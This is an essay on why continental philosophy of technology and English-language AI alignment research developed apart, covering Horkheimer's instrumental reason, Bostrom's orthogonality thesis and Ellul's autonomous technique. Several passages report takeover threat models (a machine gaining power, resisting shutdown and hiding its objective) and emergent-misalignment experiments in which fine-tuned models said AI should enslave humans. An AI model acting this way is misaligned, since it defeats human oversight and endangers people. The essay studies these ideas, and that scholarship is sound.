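# Why continental critique of technology and English-language AI alignment developed apart

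## The two traditions and the question of why they stayed apart

The continental critique of technology is a tradition of French and German thought, going back to the 1940s, that considers modern technology as a whole to be a problem for human freedom. AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what people intend, and also the tradition of thought behind that work, which developed mostly in English after about 2000. Writers in both traditions have warned that people could lose control of what they have made. Yet alignment writers have drawn little on the continental critics, even where their warnings sound nearly the same.

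### The continental critics

Max Horkheimer (1895–1973) helped found the Frankfurt School, a circle of German social theorists who started from Marx. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Max Horkheimer*, he spent the Nazi years in American exile, first in New York, where Columbia University housed his institute from 1934, and then near Los Angeles. His *Eclipse of Reason* describes a change in what people take reason to be. According to German History Intersections' *Max Horkheimer, Eclipse of Reason (1947)*, a commentary on an extract from the book, reason once supplied truths and norms that bound everyone, but came to do little more than coordinate means and ends to satisfy individual desires. What remains is instrumental reason, which is used only to find means and not to judge which ends are worth having. During the war, Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno also wrote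 *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (English edition 2002), a darker book on the same theme. In its preface, they state their aim of explaining why humanity was sinking into "a new kind of barbarism".

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French historian, sociologist and lay theologian, built his work around the word technique, by which he meant all methods rationally arrived at and aimed at efficiency. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* stresses that machines are only one part of technique, because English readers tend to take the word to mean "technology". An office procedure or a propaganda campaign is technique as much as an engine is. Ellul feared that efficiency would settle every question and leave people nothing to decide. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* describes a conference to which he sent an essay. The conference's editor hoped to put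 technology under "the control of reason", and the participants ended up disputing Ellul's doubt that such control was still possible.

Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) saw the danger in a way of seeing he called *Gestell* ("enframing"), in which everything, whether a river, a forest or eventually a human being, appears as stock to be ordered and used. His former student Hans Jonas (1903–1993), who left Germany in 1933 and later taught in New York, drew a more practical lesson. Technology had given people power over whether humanity would survive, and Jonas thought older ethics had no rules for power on that scale. He proposed a "heuristics of fear", the rule that we learn what must be protected by first imagining its loss.

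These authors differed in their politics and in their views of technology, so any claim about what continental philosophers believe needs to name the philosopher. Heidegger joined the Nazi party in the year Jonas fled Germany. Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, place Ellul and Heidegger close to a line of conservative critics who disliked modernity as such, and distinguish the Frankfurt School from that line. Horkheimer and his colleagues tied technology closely to capitalism and felt no nostalgia for a time before machines. Herbert Marcuse, another member of the school, thought that people could humanise and democratise technology, and he aimed his criticism at technocracy, the use of technical rationality to dominate.

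Analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking departments, proceeds by explicit premises, definitions and counterexamples. "Continental" philosophy covers the main European currents outside that style, among them phenomenology, existentialism and critical theory. The pairing is odd because one term names a method and the other a place. The British philosopher Bernard Williams compared it to sorting cars into front-wheel drive and Japanese. *Is There Still (if There Has Been At All) an Analytic–Continental Divide?* (d'Agostini, 2022) repeats his comparison and then partly answers it. After the Nazis took power, many of the European philosophers who worked with the new formal logic left for Britain and America, and the philosophy that stayed behind later got the name "continental".

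### The alignment tradition

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, supplied the central concept of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The damage must affect humanity as a whole, and humanity must be unable to recover from it. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually rebuild.

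Bostrom listed ways that intelligent life could end suddenly, ranked very roughly by probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than humans in virtually all fields. Bostrom imagines someone asking one to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. It does this because more matter means more computing power and its goal leaves out nearly everything people care about, not because it is malicious or gets the mathematics wrong.

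Bostrom and the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument behind the example over the following decade. They argued that machines far more capable than people are possible, and that this capability does not guarantee that the machines will share our goals. They also argued that most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable machine with the wrong goal has reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off.

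Those sentences do not estimate how likely the outcome is or when it might come. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) adds that a machine of this kind would also have an incentive to hide its objective until people could no longer interfere, which would make the danger harder to detect.

Worry about AI is older than the phrase "AI alignment", which Jha and his co-authors trace to about 2016, in the circle around Yudkowsky. They show that the phrase has since taken on several meanings. Some engineers call a system aligned when it reliably does the task its users set. OpenAI's researchers used the word this way in 2022, when they described language models that give untruthful or unhelpful answers as not aligned with their users. Other researchers ask whether a system's use worsens some social trend. By that standard, a recommender that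 maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished can still be misaligned. In the line of work from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the concern is takeover by a system that pursues the wrong ends. The social meaning is much closer to Marcuse than the takeover meaning is, so a writer who switches between them when comparing the two traditions can find agreement or conflict, whichever they want.

Both traditions have roots in an older science, cybernetics, which studies control by feedback in machines and living things. Its founder, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. Gabriel and Ghazavi quote him in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) as an early voice on value alignment.

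| Year | Work or event | Language, and first full English translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Horkheimer, *Eclipse of Reason* | English |
| 1947 | Horkheimer and Adorno, *Dialectic of Enlightenment* | German; English 1972 |
| 1954 | Ellul, *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* | French; English 1964, as *The Technological Society* |
| 1954 | Heidegger, "The Question Concerning Technology" | German; English 1977 |
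| 1979 | Jonas, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* | German; English 1984, as *The Imperative of Responsibility* |
| 2002 | Bostrom, "Existential Risks" | English |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | English |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turns the worry into a list of engineering problems | English |
| Today | Safety and alignment teams inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | English |

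A lack of translations cannot explain why the two traditions stayed apart. Every continental work in the table was available in English by 1984, eighteen years before Bostrom's paper. Horkheimer's book had never needed translating, and the historian James Schmidt describes how a colleague of Horkheimer's found fourteen copies of it in the display case at Oxford University Press's New York office in May 1947. Ellul's book had influential American sponsors, and the sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote its foreword, as the reference publisher EBSCO notes.

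### Three possible explanations

In 2002 Bostrom remarked on how little systematic work existed on existential risk. *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker 2018), a Cambridge dissertation that reads the field alongside Heidegger and two of his students, collects later remarks in the same vein. In 2009 Bostrom counted three serious books and one major paper on the subject from recent years, and in 2013 he printed a chart showing that a database search for "human extinction" found far fewer papers than one for "dung beetles". But such a search can miss work that describes the subject in other words, such as Jonas's book on the duty to keep humanity in existence.

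Perhaps the two groups study different things. Ellul and Horkheimer wrote about a whole society, including its offices, schools and markets, while an alignment researcher wants to know what one trained system will do. Gabriel and Ghazavi give this explanation some support by arguing that AI is special among technologies, despite its continuities with earlier ones. A hammer cannot respond to its surroundings, whereas an AI system can learn from them and find solutions that surprise its makers. One can sensibly ask whether such a system is disposed to be compassionate, a question that makes little sense for a pencil. A general theory of technology could therefore be right about hammers, assembly lines and television and still fail to explain what is new about AI.

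If the two traditions stayed apart because they studied different subjects, then carefully restating their paired doctrines should reveal few real contradictions. Ellul's claims about society could be true or false independently of Bostrom's claims about machines, and neither side would have lost much by ignoring the other. This explanation would be weaker if the same mechanism appeared in both literatures. The obvious candidate is competitive pressure, the incentive to adopt a faster or cheaper method because rivals will. The social meaning of "alignment" is another possible problem for the explanation, because people who use the word that way already study a machine and its society together.

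Another possibility is that the groups share a subject but hold incompatible premises about it. D'Agostini traces the split between analytic and continental philosophy to such a conflict. Continental philosophers inherited Kant's question of what makes knowledge and experience possible, while analytic philosophers inherited a new logic from Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, along with the habit of settling questions by analysing statements. Each side considered the other's starting point incompatible with its own. Rudolf Carnap, a champion of the new logic, argued that Heidegger's metaphysics rested on a logical misunderstanding.

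*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a Heideggerian reading of machine learning, shows what such a conflict looks like when the subject is AI. It treats the machine as equipment, to be judged like a hammer by how smoothly it disappears into use, and dismisses alignment as a pseudo-problem on the grounds that it is pointless to try to make a calculator care about human values. That objection fails against the takeover argument, which doesn't require a machine that cares. Jha and his co-authors count a system as misaligned in the takeover sense if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, and a system with no inner life could do that. But *The Metaphysics We Train* also holds that values are incommensurable, and that anyone who encodes them as targets for optimisation has misunderstood what they are. Alignment researchers who try to write human values into an objective have to reject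 that claim or give up the attempt.

The two traditions also conflict over what would count as a catastrophe. Bostrom's list of existential disasters includes a future in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a condition beyond present human limits. Someone like Jonas, who wanted to protect human life from technical remaking, could consider the same future a success. On Hecker's reading, Heidegger would have seen even the concern for the survival of the species as another expression of the will to master everything.

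Evidence that incompatible premises kept the two traditions apart would be a claim that one side must affirm and the other must deny, and readers who know both literatures and reject one because of it. If someone can restate a continental doctrine in terms of goals and incentives without losing what its author cared about, this explanation weakens for that doctrine. It may well hold for Heidegger and fail for Horkheimer, since the two had so little in common.

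The two traditions may instead have stayed apart because their members work in institutions that have little contact with each other. Existential risk research is largely British and American, with its own institutes, donors and conferences. According to Delanty and Harris, critical theorists also largely stopped writing about technology after the first generation, with exceptions such as the philosopher Andrew Feenberg. When Bostrom's paper appeared, Horkheimer's successors were therefore mostly working on other subjects.

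Nobody appears to have measured the distance between alignment researchers and continental philosophers, but Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured a related gap, between AI safety and AI ethics, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. AI safety grew out of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns, while AI ethics draws in part on critical theory. Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept the 6,442 that dealt with either field, and mapped who had written with whom. Researchers in the two fields study the same machines and publish at many of the same conferences, but 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

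The two fields are less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests, though. Among authors with at least two papers, the only ones included in the co-authorship map, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. The map also can't show why researchers stay apart. Researchers who disagree about what matters tend not to write papers together, so differing premises would produce the same 83.1%.

If separate institutions kept the two traditions apart, writers on each side should have reinvented the other's arguments without citing them, and those who came across the other literature should have found it useful and borrowed from it. A 1958 conference at Royaumont, near Paris, gives some reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation. It brought J. L. Austin, W. V. O. Quine and other leading analytic philosophers together with phenomenologists and existentialists, but Charles Taylor, who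 was there, later wrote that "the dialogue did not come off". One conference is thin evidence, and technology was not its subject, but the participants did have the contact that separate institutions are supposed to have prevented. The best cases for distinguishing between the explanations are therefore the few in which someone from one tradition read work from the other, since they can show whether that reader borrowed from it, objected to it, or found nothing relevant to their own work.

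## The Frankfurt School on instrumental reason, and the orthogonality thesis

Horkheimer and Bostrom both separate skill at finding means from judgement about ends, but they explain the separation very differently. Comparing their explanations is a good first test of whether the two traditions disagree.

### Objective and subjective reason

Horkheimer (1947) begins *Eclipse of Reason* by imagining an ordinary man pressed to say what reason is. The man answers that reasonable things are useful, and that any reasonable person can decide what is useful to him. Horkheimer calls this subjective reason, his name in this book for instrumental reason. It includes classifying, inferring and deducing. Someone with only this kind of reason can ask whether a purpose serves his interests, above all his own survival or that of his community, but not whether the purpose is reasonable in itself.

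Objective reason is the older idea. Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists thought that the world had a rational order, which included human beings and their proper aims. A life was reasonable to the degree that it fitted this order, so a person could be mistaken about what to want. These philosophers also accepted subjective reason, but only as a limited part of reason. In the *Republic*, Plato tries to prove that a person who lives by objective reason is also happy, which would reconcile the order of the world with self-interest.

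In Horkheimer's history, both kinds of reason existed from the start, and critical thinking slowly undermined the objective kind. Philosophers attacked myths as inventions of the human mind but replaced them with concepts they took to be objective. The Pythagoreans' theory of numbers, which grew out of myths about the stars, became Plato's theory of ideas. Later critics dismissed those concepts as inventions too. In Horkheimer's essay *End of Reason*, rationalist philosophers likewise follow their own principles until they arrive at scepticism. *Eclipse of Reason* describes the surviving kind of reason as skill at working out probabilities and so fitting means to whatever end someone already has.

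Horkheimer thought this had political consequences. He argued that people still want justice and tolerance, and constitutions still protect them, but nobody can show by reasoning that they are better than their opposites. Under free markets, many people accepted human rights as a good instrument for controlling governments and keeping the peace. If a powerful group later finds dictatorship more useful and can realistically impose it, subjective reason gives no grounds for objecting, and the group would be foolish to hold back. Horkheimer credited Bertrand Russell, his example of a philosopher with values he could not justify by reasoning, with "the courage of inconsistency" for denying that ethical judgements can be true while insisting that he would go on seeing horrible things as horrible.

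### From mastering nature to dominating people

In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno argue that people who reduce reason to a means end up using it to dominate one another. In the opening chapter, "The Concept of Enlightenment", they use "enlightenment" to mean the advance of thought in general, which they trace back as far as Homer. In their account, people set out to master nature so that they could stop fearing it. Their main example of this programme is Francis Bacon, who promised that knowledge would let people command nature.

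Horkheimer and Adorno argue that mastering things requires predicting and using them, so people grow suspicious of whatever they can't calculate or use. People also start to treat individual things as interchangeable. Horkheimer and Adorno contrast a sacrificial animal, which its community considered sacred and irreplaceable, with a laboratory rabbit, which counts only as a specimen. People then treat each other the same way. In workplaces and markets, they compare human beings as quantities and mould them to fit the production of goods. Appeals to human rights offer little protection, because critics can discredit that idea as they discredited older ones. Horkheimer and Adorno compare the enlightened mind to a dictator, who knows people "to the extent that he can manipulate them". They add that the outcome resembles the myths that enlightened thinkers had wanted to end, because people who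 once submitted to fate now submit to a natural and economic order to which they think they can only adapt.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from treating people as interchangeable units to dominating them. Doctors who run a vaccine trial also treat patients this way, usually for the patients' benefit. Horkheimer and Adorno could answer that power was involved from the beginning. A landowner like Odysseus could survey his herds from a distance because servants did the work, and in their view abstract thought grew out of that kind of distance. But this answer shows at most that calculation is useful to rulers, not that people who calculate must become rulers or subjects.

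Readers often take Horkheimer and Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment* as an indictment of reason itself. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) disputes this, citing their stated aim to "prepare the way for a positive conception of enlightenment". It also quotes Adorno on a lack of rationality, in which the apparatus of calculation and domination grows at the expense of a rational human order. On this reading, Horkheimer and Adorno wanted people to reason about more things, including the purposes of their society.

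### Habermas's repair

If reason can now only find means, it's unclear on what basis Horkheimer could condemn that condition. Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the Frankfurt School's second generation, made this objection to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. Shea's *Postmetaphysical Conundrums* (2021) discusses a similar objection by Georg Lohmann to *Eclipse of Reason*. Either Horkheimer's critique rests on a metaphysical claim about the true order of things, which contradicts his account of how metaphysics ended, or it has no basis and is only a personal protest.

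Shea thinks Horkheimer saw this trap and tried to escape it through "nonidentity thinking", which keeps in view the gap between a concept and the thing it describes. But Shea concludes that Horkheimer turned the gap into a timeless truth and so produced more metaphysics. This was awkward for Horkheimer, who had argued in the 1930s that morality can't be grounded and that social classes use metaphysics to present their own interests as laws of nature.

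Habermas proposed a different foundation in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), locating reason in the way people talk to each other. A person who seriously asserts something implicitly claims that it is true, that she has the right to say it under norms she shares with her hearer, and that she means it. The hearer can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker then owes him reasons. Habermas calls the ability to settle disagreements in this way communicative reason. He extends it to ends by holding that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion free of force and deception.

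Suppose a city wants to flood an inhabited valley to make a reservoir. An engineer can calculate how much water the valley will hold, but that doesn't settle whether the water is worth the villagers' homes. Habermas thinks people can still reason about that question. The city would have to offer reasons the villagers could accept, and having more people than the village isn't one. This gives people a way to test ends without Plato's rational cosmos, but it is weaker than Plato's test because it tells them how to examine a proposed end and leaves open which ends will pass.

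Habermas contrasts communicative reason with strategic action, in which a person uses words only to get others to do what he wants. He considers strategic talk parasitic on honest talk, since a lie works only where people usually believe each other. But he accepts that people can be very good at strategic talk, which matters when comparing him with Bostrom.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper and repeated it in *Superintelligence*. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021) quotes his wording. The thesis is that intelligence and final goals are independent axes on which possible agents can vary, so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, the "capacity for instrumental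 reasoning". His examples of goals an artificial mind could have include counting grains of sand and maximising paperclips.

The standard mathematics of decision-making shows why skill and goals look independent. A planner scores each available action *a* by its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* is a possible outcome, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the planner takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is a number measuring how well the outcome meets the goal. The planner picks the action with the highest total across all possible outcomes.

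A hypothetical planner controls the water behind a dam and has to hold it or release it over the summer. If it holds the water, it predicts a 90% chance of generating 100 units of electricity, a 10% chance of generating 50, and a 20% chance that the salmon downstream survive. If it releases the water, it expects 40 units of electricity and a 90% chance that the salmon survive. When its goal is electricity, holding scores (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 50) = 95 and releasing 40, so it holds the water. When its goal is to save the salmon, with a utility of 1 if they survive and 0 if they die, holding scores 0.2 and releasing 0.9, so it releases the water. The planner uses the same predictions and method for both goals. Better forecasts would help it pursue either one, but it could not use them to work out which goal to have.

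This picture goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that beliefs don't move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still have no desire to act on it. But in a passage quoted by Müller and Cannon, Bostrom says his thesis doesn't presuppose Hume's view. Even if moral beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves, he says, a strong enough standing desire could override them.

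The words "more or less" in Bostrom's claim allow for exceptions. Müller and Cannon take them to cover paradoxical goals, such as becoming less intelligent. A very simple system may also be unable to hold a very complicated goal. The claim concerns what is possible in principle, so it leaves open how likely any particular combination of intelligence and goal is. Engineers might find some goals much easier to produce than others.

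### Whether the two accounts contradict each other

Horkheimer and Bostrom agree that skill at finding means doesn't guarantee good ends. Horkheimer writes that, on the subjective view, thought "serves any particular endeavor, good or bad". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Müller and Cannon quote, considers an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. This is very close to Horkheimer's definition of subjective reason, but Horkheimer offered his as a diagnosis, while Russell's describes what AI researchers set out to build.

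Horkheimer and Bostrom differ over where the separation between reason and ends comes from. Horkheimer sees it as historical damage, because people once used reason to judge ends and then lost confidence that they could. Bostrom considers it a fact about possible minds that holds in every historical period.

Horkheimer's and Bostrom's claims are compatible. Even if Horkheimer is right that some ends are reasonable in themselves, Bostrom's thesis would be false only if every sufficiently skilled planner had to discover and adopt those ends, which Horkheimer doesn't claim. He describes a society that gets better at finding means while it loses the ability to judge ends, which is possible only if skill at the first doesn't guarantee skill at the second. He even concedes that reason "has never really directed social reality".

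Bostrom's orthogonality thesis could be true even if people can reason about ends. In *Superintelligence*, he points out that the thesis is about intelligence, not rationality or reason. There might be moral facts that a fully rational agent would act on, and a machine could be excellent at planning without being fully rational.

The Frankfurt School's critique of instrumental reason and the orthogonality thesis are compatible as originally stated. They conflict only when someone treats skill at planning as the whole of reason, and not everyone who works on alignment does. Gabriel and Ghazavi, for example, call the instrumental conception of intelligence "only one view" from a family of definitions.

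Horkheimer's history may also help explain why engineers build this kind of mind, a question Bostrom's thesis leaves open. Russell describes a "standard model" in which researchers build optimising machines and give them objectives. Müller and Cannon add that even philosophers of decision theory have paid little attention to how an agent might revise its utility function. Horkheimer would probably say that researchers defined intelligence as the pursuit of given objectives because their culture already thought of reason that way. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum used Horkheimer's term "instrumental reason" to make a similar complaint in 1976. A simpler explanation is that researchers can measure how well a machine reaches a fixed goal, but can't easily measure how wisely it chooses one. Horkheimer might reply that a preference for what people can measure is part of the way of thinking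 he described.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that the usual argument for existential risk from AI depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept the first premise only for general intelligence, like a human being's but greater, which a machine would need to escape human control. They accept the second only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal that someone else has set.

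Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier because it deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to take into account that electricity, money and human opponents also affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could widen its view that far would not also consider whether winning at chess matters.

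Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent player of the board game Go. People who argue that AI poses an existential risk expect the player to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and to consider killing everyone to improve its chances, but they don't expect it to conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to expect the first kind of reasoning and not the second. They allow that someone could defend the distinction by denying that any goal is better than any other, but they say that people who use the argument should then state and justify that assumption.

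Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal and would still almost always keep it. He imagines a paperclip-maximising machine considering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. It would switch under unusual pressure, for example if a stronger machine threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it changed its goal and promised it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did.

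Häggström answers the Go player case by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible", since an agent may be able to consider a thought without accepting it. The machine can consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, but it won't accept it, because to this machine negative utility means fewer games won. He notes that greater intelligence also makes an agent less likely to accept false statements, such as that the moon consists of green cheese.

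Horkheimer had described Häggström's paperclip argument in general terms more than seventy years earlier. From the subjective point of view, he wrote, people can discuss which of two aims is better only if both serve a third and higher one. Häggström's machine compares paperclips with ecosystems in this way. Häggström goes further and suggests viewing all intelligence as instrumental, since he can't think of any part of it that doesn't serve some goal. He also suggests that people's flexibility about their goals may be a symptom of confusion. Horkheimer would have taken this as evidence for his diagnosis, but the paperclip argument could still be right about how such a machine would behave.

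Häggström answers the charge that the risk argument is invalid. A chess-playing machine can extend its reasoning from the board to the power station because doing so helps it win, and this gives it no reason to question the goal of winning. The distinction between widening its reasoning and questioning its goal, which Müller and Cannon call arbitrary, therefore has a basis. But the reply assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, and Häggström admits that this makes part of his reasoning circular.

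He also says that defeating it would require three things to be true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but can't rule it out, so he thinks it makes catastrophe less likely, though still possible. He also points out that it wouldn't necessarily save anyone, because the true morality might require a machine to replace humans with something that feels more pleasure.

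Plato's objective reason might meet these conditions, if knowing the good is enough to make an agent pursue it. Habermas's communicative reason doesn't, because it binds only those who are trying to reach agreement. A machine acting strategically could understand every argument the villagers made and still flood the valley. Someone can therefore accept both Habermas's account of how people should test their ends and Bostrom's thesis.

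Despite their criticism, Müller and Cannon expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

### Adorno and Horkheimer against Bostrom's ethics

Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, uses *Dialectic of Enlightenment* to criticise Bostrom's ethics, but his argument does not involve the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom proposes the rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Højme objects that this rule depends on a numerical comparison taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and on the idea that humanity has general values. He thinks Bostrom treats the arithmetic as an absolute authority and the values as universal, as Horkheimer and Adorno accused enlightened thinkers of doing.

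Højme also asks whose survival Bostrom has in mind. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth and only a few people could leave by spacecraft, he expects the rich and well connected would take the seats. The species would survive, and if the concern is for "Earth-originating intelligent life," it wouldn't matter which people had died.

Højme's charge about arithmetic is the weaker part of his case. He attributes to Parfit the view that extinction is infinitely worse than the death of 99.9% of humanity, but Parfit claimed only that the difference was very great. A person can also count lives without believing that counting settles every moral question. Højme's question about who decides is harder to answer, and the orthogonality thesis makes it more pressing. If intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, someone has to choose them. Bostrom proposes giving part of that work to the superintelligence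 and having people review its suggestions. Højme replies that the reviewers would bring back the disagreements the machine was supposed to resolve.

A later exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum popular with people concerned about existential risk, was about the causes of historical atrocities. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* names fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. A commenter brought up the Frankfurt School's view that calculating reason can itself serve domination. David Althaus defended the post and rejected that explanation. He argued that people can be competent without being moral when they abandon Enlightenment values but keep the technology. Nazi Germany, he said, rejected those values from the start "and kept the trains running". He added that barbarism is much older than modernity.

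Both sides agreed that a society can be technically competent and morally ruined, but they disagreed about the cause. Althaus's point about ancient barbarism is an objection to anyone who blames modern institutions alone. It is a weaker objection to Horkheimer and Adorno, who found the same pattern in Homer. But they define enlightenment so widely, to include everything from the *Odyssey* to the assembly line, that almost no society is left to compare with the enlightened ones, which makes it hard to test whether enlightenment causes domination. Adorno also described the disaster as a lack of rationality, which is closer to Althaus's view than their disagreement suggests.

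### Goals and abilities in trained models

Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible in principle, but experiments can show how goals and abilities go together in the systems that companies actually train. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of ordinary requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On a selected set of questions about other subjects, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, the training didn't have this broad effect. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026 that reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

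These answers show that a fairly small amount of training can turn a capable, helpful model into one that often says harmful things. They don't establish that the model had a final goal in Bostrom's sense, since a model can express a hostile opinion without pursuing it. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect with other harmful training material, such as bad medical advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their models' answers were coherent up to 99% of the time. Bad behaviour therefore didn't require a confused model or a particular level of ability, which is roughly what someone who accepted the orthogonality thesis would expect.

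But the same experiments count against the idea that designers can set each goal separately. Betley and his colleagues trained a model in one narrow habit, and it developed a set of broader attitudes as well. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI traced a similar effect partly to a pattern inside the model that they linked to a "toxic persona". They reversed the effect with a few hundred harmless training examples. A plausible explanation is that the models learned from human writing, where characters who secretly sabotage other people's work are often malicious in other ways too.

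Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), found another connection between ability and values. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models had more consistent preferences, which were also more like one another's. If goals varied freely with ability in practice, these preferences should not have converged. However, developers train large models on much of the same text, so the similarity may come from their data rather than their intelligence. The shared preferences also weren't always good, and some models valued human lives differently depending on nationality.

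## Ellul's thesis that technique is autonomous

Ellul went further than Horkheimer. He thought the search for efficient means had become the main force shaping society, and that people no longer directed it.

### Ellul's definition, and the older kind of technique

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) describes technique as made up of rational methods with "absolute efficiency", by which he means the best that people can achieve at a given stage of development. People used methods long before the modern era, to split flints or pick fruit for example, and Ellul calls these technical operations. The modern phenomenon begins when people consciously compare methods, calculate which works best and look for the "one best means" of doing everything. He contrasts an African swordsmith, who shaped a blade without calculating anything, with the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who tabulated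 the efficiency of Zulu swords.

According to Ellul, techniques were few, local and slow to change until the eighteenth century. Roman law stopped at Rome's borders, whereas Turkey and Japan later adopted Napoleon's legal code. The great sword of sixteenth-century Swiss soldiers came in at least nine forms, because each smith worked in his own way and cared about how the weapon looked. Nobody had shown that one form was best, so smiths didn't have to adopt a single design. People could also refuse a technical civilisation altogether, as Romans did when they withdrew to the country or lived as hermits.

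This picture overstates how free people were in the past. The slaves who worked a Roman landowner's estate could not withdraw to the country as he could. Ellul's contrast requires only the narrower and more plausible claim that custom and rulers constrained people differently in different places, and that no method had yet replaced its rivals everywhere by working better.

Ellul thought five conditions produced modern technique when they happened to coincide around 1800. Europeans had accumulated centuries of technical experience, their population was growing, and their economy suited new methods. Old social groups and taboos had weakened, and people had formed a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, stresses that this makes the origin a coincidence, whereas Heidegger saw modern technology as the outcome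 of a destiny thousands of years old. The Canadian philosopher George Grant considered the lack of interest in origins a main weakness of Ellul's book, because Grant traced technological society to Western Christianity. Ellul thought people now had to live with modern technique, whatever had caused it.

### Six characteristics of modern technique

Ellul also calls modern technique rational and artificial, but he considers those features too familiar to discuss. Heystee goes through the six that Ellul does discuss.

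Automatism of choice means that calculation replaces decision. Suppose a factory manager finds that one packing line fills 400 boxes an hour and another fills 300 at the same cost. In Ellul's view, she doesn't choose the first line, just as she doesn't choose that 4 is greater than 3. But somebody had to decide to count boxes and not injuries, and that decision wasn't a calculation. Ellul partly answers this in his last chapter, where he argues that technicians looking for goals will accept only those they can calculate. This explains why some goals are dropped, but people must still choose among the measurable ones.

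Ellul uses the term "self-augmentation" for the way technical solutions create problems that people then solve with more technique. *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's sociology, points out that cars led to congestion, pollution and urban sprawl, and that engineers responded with further inventions. Heystee's examples from AI are image recognition and language processing, which people needed to handle the data that earlier techniques had produced. One development often raises problems in several fields, so Ellul expects growth to accelerate, though he allows that particular fields can stall. He thinks it matters little who makes the next discovery, because earlier ones have already prepared the way for it.

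The third characteristic, monism (*unicité* in French), is that all techniques form a single whole, from which people cannot take the good parts and leave the bad. Ellul's main example is nuclear energy. He argues that researchers had to develop the atomic bomb before they could develop the power station. The history only partly supports this. Physicists in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb exploded, although they built it for the bomb programme. West Germany and Japan later ran nuclear power stations without ever building a bomb, so a country could have nuclear power without the bomb once others had done the early research.

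Techniques also link together, because each one makes others necessary. More productive machines required new ways of selling goods. Factories drew workers into cities, which then needed planning, and mass amusement to make life there tolerable. Software engineers today depend on mines and schools, and Heystee expects both to depend increasingly on software.

The universalism of technique is both geographical and cultural. Ports, ships and railways became much alike across the world because they had to work together. Technique also spread into activities that seem far from engineering. A novelist or film director, for example, depends on techniques of finance and telecommunication to reach an audience.

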